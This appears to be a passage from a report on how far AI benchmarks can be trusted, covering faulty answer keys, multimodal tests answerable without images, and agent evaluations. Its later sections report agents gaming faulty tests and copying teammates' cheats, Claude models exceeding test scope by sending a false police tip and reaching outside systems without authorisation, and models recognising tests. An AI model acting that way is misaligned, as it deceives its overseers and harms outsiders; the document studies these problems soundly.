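Agent benchmarks have similar faults. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, states that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or wording. Besides wrong answer keys, the problems listed in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the 26 remaining tasks, include flights on past dates and answers that require the agent to cancel a booking against the airline's policy. An agent that followed the policy would lose marks. Test questions can also leak into an agent's program. *TAU-bench Airline* records that the leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained test questions.

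Faulty keys can also raise scores, and those faults are harder to notice because nobody investigates when a model passes with a wrong answer. OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had trouble with. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects the answer key of a long-document benchmark, also began with questions that one system had failed, and acknowledges that the overall error rate is therefore unknown. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Rabanser and colleagues explain that τ-bench compares the airline's final database with a target version, so an agent can presumably pass by doing nothing whenever the right response is to refuse the customer's request.

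When people or models grade answers, researchers can check how often the graders agree. The agreement rate needs a correction for chance, since two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no corrected rate. He chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

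### Margins of error and selective reporting

Part of any score is luck in the choice of questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The vendor's 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions of that kind is probably between 86% and 94%. A rival that scores 87% on the same questions got six fewer right. If the two models differ on only six questions, all of which the vendor's model got right, the difference is probably real. If the vendor's model alone got 16 questions right and the rival alone got ten, chance could easily explain the difference. Readers can't tell these cases apart from total scores alone.

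Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2017 contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using 15 years of survey data. When the organisers repeatedly redrew the test set from the same data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time. This instability did little harm to the main finding, because every model predicted poorly, but the ranking would have misled anyone who wanted to pick the best model.

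Chance inflates a benchmark score more when a developer reports only the best of several results. For example, a developer might test ten versions of a model on the same 200 questions and publish only the highest score. If all ten were equally good and chance affected each separately, the published score would be about three points above that version's true level. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

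Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 benchmarks that appeared in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. Only MMLU, a test of general knowledge, appeared in documents from all five. BBQ, which tests for social bias, appeared only in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company may have good reasons to leave out a test, such as known faults in its answer key. But a buyer who sees only the published scores can't tell whether the company left out a test for a good reason or because its model scored poorly.

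### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can accurately measure everything it tests and still omit what someone needs to know. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the code, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research on its own. Caban says this holds for the entire public benchmark corpus.

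The original analysis, by Prandi and colleagues, was much narrower. They studied six benchmarks and left out tests of coding and mathematics, which they considered less relevant to safety. Nearly nine in ten of their questions came from two of the benchmarks, MMLU and BBQ. MMLU tests general knowledge and BBQ tests bias, so neither would be expected to measure self-replication. The finding is still a useful warning against treating good scores on these standard tests as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that no public test of abilities such as self-replication exists.

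Gaps are harder to spot when a benchmark has a broad name. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a description of a use and finds relevant questions in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A search for programming in Python returns many questions, but a search for programming in Go returns far fewer. A high score for "programming" is therefore weaker evidence for a company that writes its software in Go. The hospital could search for questions about chest X-rays with referral notes. A short list of results would suggest that these benchmarks barely test that use, which the vendor's brochure probably doesn't mention.

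### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks became popular because they made claims of progress much easier to check. In 1966, before benchmarks were common, the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers kept promising machines that could see or translate within a few years, but failed to deliver them. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of this work, adopted a stricter arrangement with a specific task, public data for building the systems, and a score on data the builders had not seen.

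Benchmarks are still useful because a laboratory can run one on every new version of a model, and anyone else can repeat the test and compare different companies' models on the same questions. A trial with a hospital's radiologists would be better evidence of how a model would perform there, but nobody could run one for every model on the market.

Defenders also point out that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. In one study that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers tested 16 models trained on ImageNet on other image classification tasks, and the models' ranking hardly changed. If that pattern held for medical tasks, an exam score would be a reasonable way to find promising models, even though the exam includes no X-rays.

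But the pattern doesn't always hold, even within a single subject. Diddee and colleagues found that models that ranked at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when asked to complete a passage on the same subject instead. The hospital's task differs from a written exam in format and in many other ways.

Larger and newer models tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores on two tests may correlate simply because both reflect general ability. They may also correlate because the training data contains the answers to both. Prandi and colleagues mention research that found general ability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. In that case, a close correlation with general knowledge tests is a reason to doubt that a safety benchmark measures safety.

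A correlation across many models is much weaker evidence about the few that a buyer is likely to consider. Suppose exam scores and accuracy on referrals had a correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of models, from very weak to very strong. Among the leading models, exam scores might have only a tenth of that spread. If the relationship between the two measures were otherwise the same, the correlation among the leading models would be about 0.2. A hospital could sensibly use the exam to cut a list of 20 models to five, but would learn very little from it about which of the five to buy.

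## Do multimodal benchmarks test whether a model uses the image?

The hospital's model will have to read X-rays, so a benchmark with images should be more useful to the hospital than a text-only one, provided the questions require the images. If a model can answer most of them from the text alone, the benchmark has poor construct validity as a test of vision.

A model has several ways to answer a question about an image without using the image. Sometimes the question contains the answer. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, give the example "What color is the green tiger in the image?" General knowledge can also be enough. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, point out that a model can estimate a refrigerator's height from what it learned about appliances in training. They also found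 patterns in the answers to CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about images. Among the questions that ask which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that offer them, and a bookcase is right in none of the 42 that offer it. Finally, a model may have memorised the question and its answer.

### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how leading models respond to questions about images they haven't been given. Their 200 questions, in 20 categories, included "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question without an image or any hint that one was missing. They call a response a mirage if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing.

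Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and found no acute abnormality. Gemini-3-Pro counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat products, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought them back.

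This matters to the hospital because software sometimes fails to attach a file. A report like GPT-5's could send a patient with a collapsed lung to the back of the queue. False alarms are also likely. For each of five kinds of medical image, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis without attaching the image. It named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. The researchers told the model that an image was attached, which makes the test rather harsh.

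Other researchers have since found similar rates in more models and tried to reduce them. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models. They cut the rate to 7.5% by using a separate network to check whether the image matched the question and withholding the answer if it didn't. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that lowered the rate from 45–88% to 3–18%. The method eliminated mirages for blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image from the right field, which for the hospital would mean another patient's X-ray. The trained models also declined some questions that came with a good image.

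### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues ran four models from 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

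ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters, which cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations also described X-rays, and the researchers could not distinguish some of these explanations from genuine ones.

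A model can get the highest score on this benchmark without being able to read X-rays, so a vendor's high score on it is weak evidence that the vendor's model can read them. The result does not show that the larger models rely on the same patterns as the small one. The comparison with radiologists was also unfair, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists presumably were not.

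The researchers also compared two ways of testing without images. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse when asked to guess in 23 categories, better in five and the same in two. They suspect that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing, but they acknowledge that this is untested. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess, in order to find questions that don't need the picture, will miss some of them.

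### Correcting for chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise their results with a simple ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

They don't correct it for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right without images and 80% with them. Its mirage score is 0.75. But random guessing would give 25%, so a fairer comparison subtracts that from both figures:

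corrected score = (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.64

Correcting for chance matters more when questions have fewer options. On yes-or-no questions, a model that gets 50% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 0.63, even though guessing would also give 50%. The corrected score is zero. One of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, so chance may explain part of the high scores on these benchmarks.

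The paper's own counts for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, also show the effect. GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, for a raw score of 0.71 and a corrected score of 0.57. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% and 69% correctly, for scores of 0.47 and 0.25. These counts seem to conflict with the claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount images added, because images added 37 points to Gemini-3-Pro's 32. The counts may come from a separate run. On all three benchmarks with such counts, Gemini-3-Pro was also the most accurate of three models with images and the least accurate without them, so better models may not always depend more on text.

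### How many questions need the picture?

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks by sending only the text to five smaller models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, eight times per question. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the university-level benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed. The researchers judged 41% of all the questions too easy to answer from the text.

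A test like this shows only what models can already answer. To find out what a model could learn to answer, Brown and colleagues advise designers to "train on the test set" before releasing it. They divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They compare the results with those of the same model before training.

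Brown and colleagues' clearest example is VSI-Bench, which has questions about rooms filmed on video, such as how many chairs there are or how big the room is. Training raised a text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 because the answers follow patterns that can be learned without the video. For instance, over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". These patterns can also make a higher score look like better vision. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 similar questions about other rooms, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

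On MMMU the training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that its success came mostly from general knowledge. If so, rebalancing the answers would do little to fix the problem, because the model would still have that knowledge.

Not every multimodal benchmark can be answered without the image. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports that accuracy on GMAI-MMBench, a medical benchmark, was close to the chance level of 23.8% when black images replaced the real ones.

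### What a model does when it has the image

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model does when the image is there. A model that could answer 60% of the questions from the text alone might still examine the image every time. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone cannot show whether an answer given with an image depends on it. The test can also overstate how much a model uses images, because a model that always declines to answer when the image is missing would have a mirage score of zero, however little it used the images it did receive.

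Swapping images is more informative. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight freely downloadable systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. For the questions about whether a patient had a certain finding, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. A perfect model's answer would always change if the two patients differed on that finding and stay the same if they didn't. The table shows how often correct answers changed in six of the systems.

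| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, same status | Changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 24% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no images) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 14% | 15% |

The top three models do use the X-ray, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same when a new X-ray reversed the correct answer. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, so it reacted to the change of image without following the finding.

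Measuring accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. On 452 questions where every patient had the finding, the text-only model nearly always answered yes and so scored 91.8%, higher than the three multimodal models that do use the X-ray. Answering yes every time would have scored 100%. In a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The study doesn't include the leading commercial models, which may well do better.

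A model can also use an image without relying on its details. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gradually degraded the images in several benchmarks and tested seven open models. One benchmark, POPE, asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. Accuracy was 94% to 98% with the full photograph and 50% to 57% with none, so the models clearly needed it. But with three-quarters of the photograph blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%. When the researchers blacked out only the object, the models still answered yes in 67% to 94% of cases. Part of the reason may be that the black patch kept the object's outline, and an outline such as a baseball glove's is quite good evidence of what the object is. Covering the object with a plain box, which hides its outline, lowered the range to 44% to 84%. The models were probably also inferring the object from the rest of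 the scene.

Newer commercial models have a subtler version of this problem. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on statements about computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks. In one scene, a cube would fit easily through a gap but looks too wide because it is nearer the camera. The statements are balanced so that the flat appearance of the picture gives the right answer exactly half the time, and the wording gives no clue. At low reasoning effort, the three models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when appearances were right than when they were misleading. On the medium-difficulty scenes, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when appearances were right and 61% when they were misleading. Some of the misleading scenes were also harder for other reasons, and excluding the two affected types of question reduced the gap to 7 to 29 points. These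 models answered from the picture but often misjudged the scene it showed. Visual errors also caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Repairing the tests

The easiest fix is to report the model's score without images and the chance level next to its usual score. Also testing the model with swapped images makes this control stronger. But the control only identifies questions that can be answered without the image and doesn't remove them from the test.

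Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, removes questions that models can answer without the images. They run every model they want to compare without images and delete any question that at least one model gets right. Optionally, they also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, then delete any other questions it can answer. Finally, they run all the models with images on the remaining questions.

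Without its optional step, B-Clean kept about a quarter of the questions across three benchmarks. Many of the deleted questions probably did need the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete all of those. The remaining questions are also unusual, because some have wording that points to a wrong answer. That may be why accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61–69% to 15–23%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

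Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with those of other models. Two models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, though in both cases only a few questions separated them afterwards. Yuan and colleagues, who also removed questions that were faulty or too easy for current models, found that the ranking of 27 models barely changed (a correlation of 0.98), although average scores fell by about 20%. Text clues seem to inflate scores more than they change the overall ranking. Inflated scores are the bigger problem for the hospital, which needs to know how often a model will be right.

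Brown and colleagues filtered VSI-Bench with rules based on its answer patterns and removed 54% of the questions. The trained video model scored 12.4 points higher with video than without it before the filtering, and 16.7 points higher afterward. Removing the same number of questions at random did not change the gap. But the model still scored 32.0 without video on the filtered benchmark, and the filter changed the mix of questions by removing 86% of one type and 2% of another.

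Designers can instead rebalance the questions, though this removes only the patterns they think to look for. VQA v2, an older benchmark, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the images can get at most one of the two right. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, has equal numbers of yes and no answers and spreads correct options evenly across answer positions. It also excludes question templates that nearly always had the same answer. Even so, it was possible to score 49.4% without the scans, compared with 39.5% by chance. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions.

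Another approach is to use images that contradict common sense, so that general knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues generated pictures such as a black banana and a cat towering over a city. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, scored 60% on them and 86% on ordinary pictures, while people scored 96% on the strange ones. When noise replaced the pictures, the models still averaged about 95% on one type of question about ordinary scenes. All eight models are now old, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the first drafts of the questions, which could have helped it. Even with newer models, failing to recognise a burning ice cube would be weak evidence of how well a model reads X-rays, where the strange cases are of a different kind.

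Asadi and colleagues recommend private test sets, which prevent models from memorising the questions. But in their own experiment, the small text-only model also came first on ReXVQA's private questions, because those questions followed the same patterns as the public ones. Keeping the questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key.

### Broader tests of trustworthiness

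Other multimodal tests cover more than accuracy. MMDT, a set of tests published in 2025, covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, and how models handle deliberate attacks and unfamiliar data. It tests both models that generate images and models that answer questions about them. This range is closer to what a buyer needs than a single score, and it overlaps with that of *VHELM*.

Robustness and fairness results mean little unless the model uses the image. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question about an X-ray, so no attacker could change its answer by altering the X-ray, and its accuracy would be just as high on blurred images from an unfamiliar machine. Its miss rate would be zero for every group of patients because it never answers no. A tester could easily mistake this for robustness and fairness, but could avoid the mistake by first checking whether the answers change when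 they should.

### Are text clues legitimate?

One could argue that a high score is fine even if it comes partly from the text. Good radiologists also read the referral note, and a model that ignored a patient's sudden chest pain would be worse.

The objection is right about clues that will still be there in use. If a note mentions a fall, some injuries are more likely, both in the hospital and in the test. But other clues are accidents of how someone built the benchmark, such as most answers being "2" or a bookcase never being the closer object. A model that relies on such accidents will lose that advantage when it is used with real patients.

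Even when the other clues are legitimate, a benchmark score doesn't show whether a model uses the image unless someone measures what the image adds. *ModaLens* (2026) measured this for medical models that receive a report along with the image. Averaged over patients with and without each finding, accuracy was 77.0% with the report alone, 66.5% with the image alone and 71.7% with both. These results don't show that the images misled the models, because the answer key came from reports, and a model that correctly noticed something the report had missed would have been marked wrong. To learn whether the X-ray helps, the hospital would need an answer key from radiologists who had examined the images themselves.

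An evaluation of a model that uses both clinical notes and X-rays would also need to look separately at cases where the two suggest different diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients in the test set have a collapsed lung, and 80 of their notes mention sudden chest pain or a recent injury. A model that flagged every such note would find those 80 without using the X-rays. Testing it on the other 20, and on healthy patients whose notes sound alarming, would show whether it can read the images. Those 20 patients also have the greatest need for a model that can read their X-rays, because nobody suspected a collapsed lung when they were referred.

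## Can tests vouch for a system meant to handle any task?

The hospital knows what its model is for, so it can choose which X-rays and notes to test it on. Nobody can do this for GPT-6 Astra, because its users might ask for anything from a circuit board to a tax return.

### An average over which tasks?

The hospital's accuracy figure estimates the share of future referrals that the model will read correctly. "Any intellectual task" doesn't define a comparable set of cases, so an average score depends on which tasks the testers choose. Suppose model A completes 90% of coding tasks and 60% of tasks with images, while model B completes 75% and 80%. If four-fifths of a test is coding and the rest involves images, A scores 84% and B scores 76%. If those proportions are reversed, A scores 66% and B scores 79%. Both tests are sound, but they suit different users. Adding more tasks doesn't help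 unless somebody knows the right proportions, and those change as people find new uses for a model.

Reynolds relates the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, but it is also "grue", an invented word that covers things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and all other things if they are blue. The evidence fits both words equally well, but if all emeralds are grue, the first one examined after that date will be blue. Similarly, a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning, or only at questions that come with the relevant texts, or only at questions from familiar sources. More questions of the same kind can't show which description is right, so a tester has to change something, such as by withholding the texts. A general system has far more rival descriptions than anyone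 could test this way.

### Definitions of AGI as targets

Another approach is to define general ability first and then test for it. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on comparisons with people. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one matches the top 10%, and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%. They placed the leading chatbots of the time at the "emerging" level, roughly that of an unskilled person. Because the levels compare models with people, a score keeps its meaning when newer models appear. But the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to count.

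Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI by abilities instead of tasks. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten equally weighted abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and the storage of new memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it would forget by the next day whatever a colleague had taught it. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful than the total.

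Researchers also disagree about which abilities to test. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from a leading theory of human intelligence and included working memory and speed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, draw on the same tradition in psychology but consider working memory and speed not very informative about AI systems. The disagreement matters because the theory describes how abilities go together in people. A person who can do long division can almost certainly count the mugs on a shelf, but it is much less safe to assume the same of a model.

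Even a model that met one of these definitions would still need evidence for each step from its score to a particular use.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to make predictions about new tasks without first agreeing on a list of tasks. A language model first rates how much each question demands on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. Ratings range from 0, meaning the question doesn't need the ability at all, to 5 or more. The model rates the questions using written guides with three example questions for every level.

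One of their examples is a well-known puzzle in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

The other two scales measure features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. Volume is how much the question contains. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

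Next, the researchers run a model on the rated questions and plot its success rate against the demand on each scale. The model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The scales have no upper limit, so a better model can score higher without a new scale.

The last step is to compare the model's profile with the demands of a new task. In the researchers' illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. The comparison also shows which ability would have to improve. In practice, a small statistical model called an assessor learns from past results how to turn the ratings into a probability of success.

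A single score can't show that a system will handle any task. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on problems from a US mathematics contest, but someone relying only on that average would predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

The researchers tested the method on 15 language models. The assessors predicted success on individual questions better than two common alternatives, one based on numerical summaries of the questions' text and the other on a fine-tuned language model. Their advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks. Testing on new tasks is right for a general system, but an assessor can outperform both alternatives and still not be accurate enough to rely on. A buyer would also want to know how well calibrated its predictions are.

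The unfamiliar tasks also came from existing benchmarks, which are much tidier than office work. The researchers say that interactive and more realistic evaluations pose further problems. They also designed their scales for language models, so the hospital would need a new one for reading X-rays. Even if a task is easy on every scale, a model can still fail it for a reason that no scale covers.

The method still has practical uses. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which saves computing time. Zhou and colleagues suggest using predictions to identify the tasks on which a model is safe to use, and to reject requests that it would probably get wrong. Those predictions cover what a model can do but not how an agent with tools will behave when nobody is watching, though the researchers think others could add scales for such tendencies.

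### Agents that see each other's work

Agents increasingly work in teams, but testers usually run them one at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to examine whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

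Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Some problems may also prompt more cheating than others, so agents working on them would both see and commit more cheats. To rule this out, Vaid ran further experiments with prepared files. One accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

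These results suggest that tests of single agents could mislead a buyer choosing between models. Before any cheat appeared in the file, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%, a difference small enough to be chance. After one accepted cheat appeared, GPT-4.1 cheated much more often than Terra, at 86% compared with 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

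A rough calculation shows why the cheating rate of single agents is a poor guide to the rate in a team. Suppose ten agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. If the system accepts that cheat and the others see it, 94% of them may cheat in the next round. Allowing for the chance that no one cheats in the first round, the expected rate in the next is about 50%, seven times the rate for single agents.

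Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat shows them a method that works when every honest solution has failed. Early warnings worked better. When the file contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

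The cheating didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. All the tasks were programming problems with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often agents would start cheating in ordinary work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less artificial case. A research agent found a flaw in the program that checked its proofs. The false proofs that the program accepted were automatically saved to a shared library, where other agents found them.

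Vaid recommends that evaluations of leading models let agents see other agents' graded work. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found in August 2026 that the system cards published with new models contained almost no tests of groups of agents. Anderson also points out that someone can divide a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and give each to a different agent. Each agent might then pass a safety test of its own part while the group does the harm.

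### Tests that reach the outside world

An agent's behaviour also depends on where it works, and the most realistic setting for a test is the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to escape limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

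In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The instructions had ruled out logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A tester who sends an agent to random web pages can't list in advance everything it should not do there.

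Other tests have had more serious effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Testers had switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks in all these tests, so the results give little indication of how often released products would do the same.

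Even finding out what had happened was difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed one of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

Tests like these risk harming people who never agreed to take part. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This protects the public, but an agent in an offline simulation of the web encounters fewer unexpected situations, and the simulation may be easier to recognise as a test.

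### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model may state this in its output or reasoning, or show it only in its internal activity. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

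More recent figures measure how often models recognise a test without being asked. A summary of a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the rate rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. For these figures, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge decides whether awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice.

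By contrast, the rate has fallen for OpenAI's models. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI's is based on what the model writes and the other is based on internal activity. OpenAI's lower rate could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less.

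To see how recognition weakens the evidence, suppose a model recognises a share r of its test cases. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Testers then observe

observed rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Ordinary use depends on b, the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not recognise a test. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so a is zero and b is the observed rate divided by (1 − r), where r is the share of tests it recognises. If testers observe misbehaviour in 1% of cases and r is 43%, b is 1.75%, which is not much higher than the observed rate. If r is 90%, b is 10%, and if r is 99%, b could be 100%, so the test would show almost nothing about ordinary use.

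This calculation assumes that the recognised cases are otherwise typical. If the model mostly recognises the contrived scenarios that test for serious harm, its good behaviour in those scenarios is weak evidence even when r is low.

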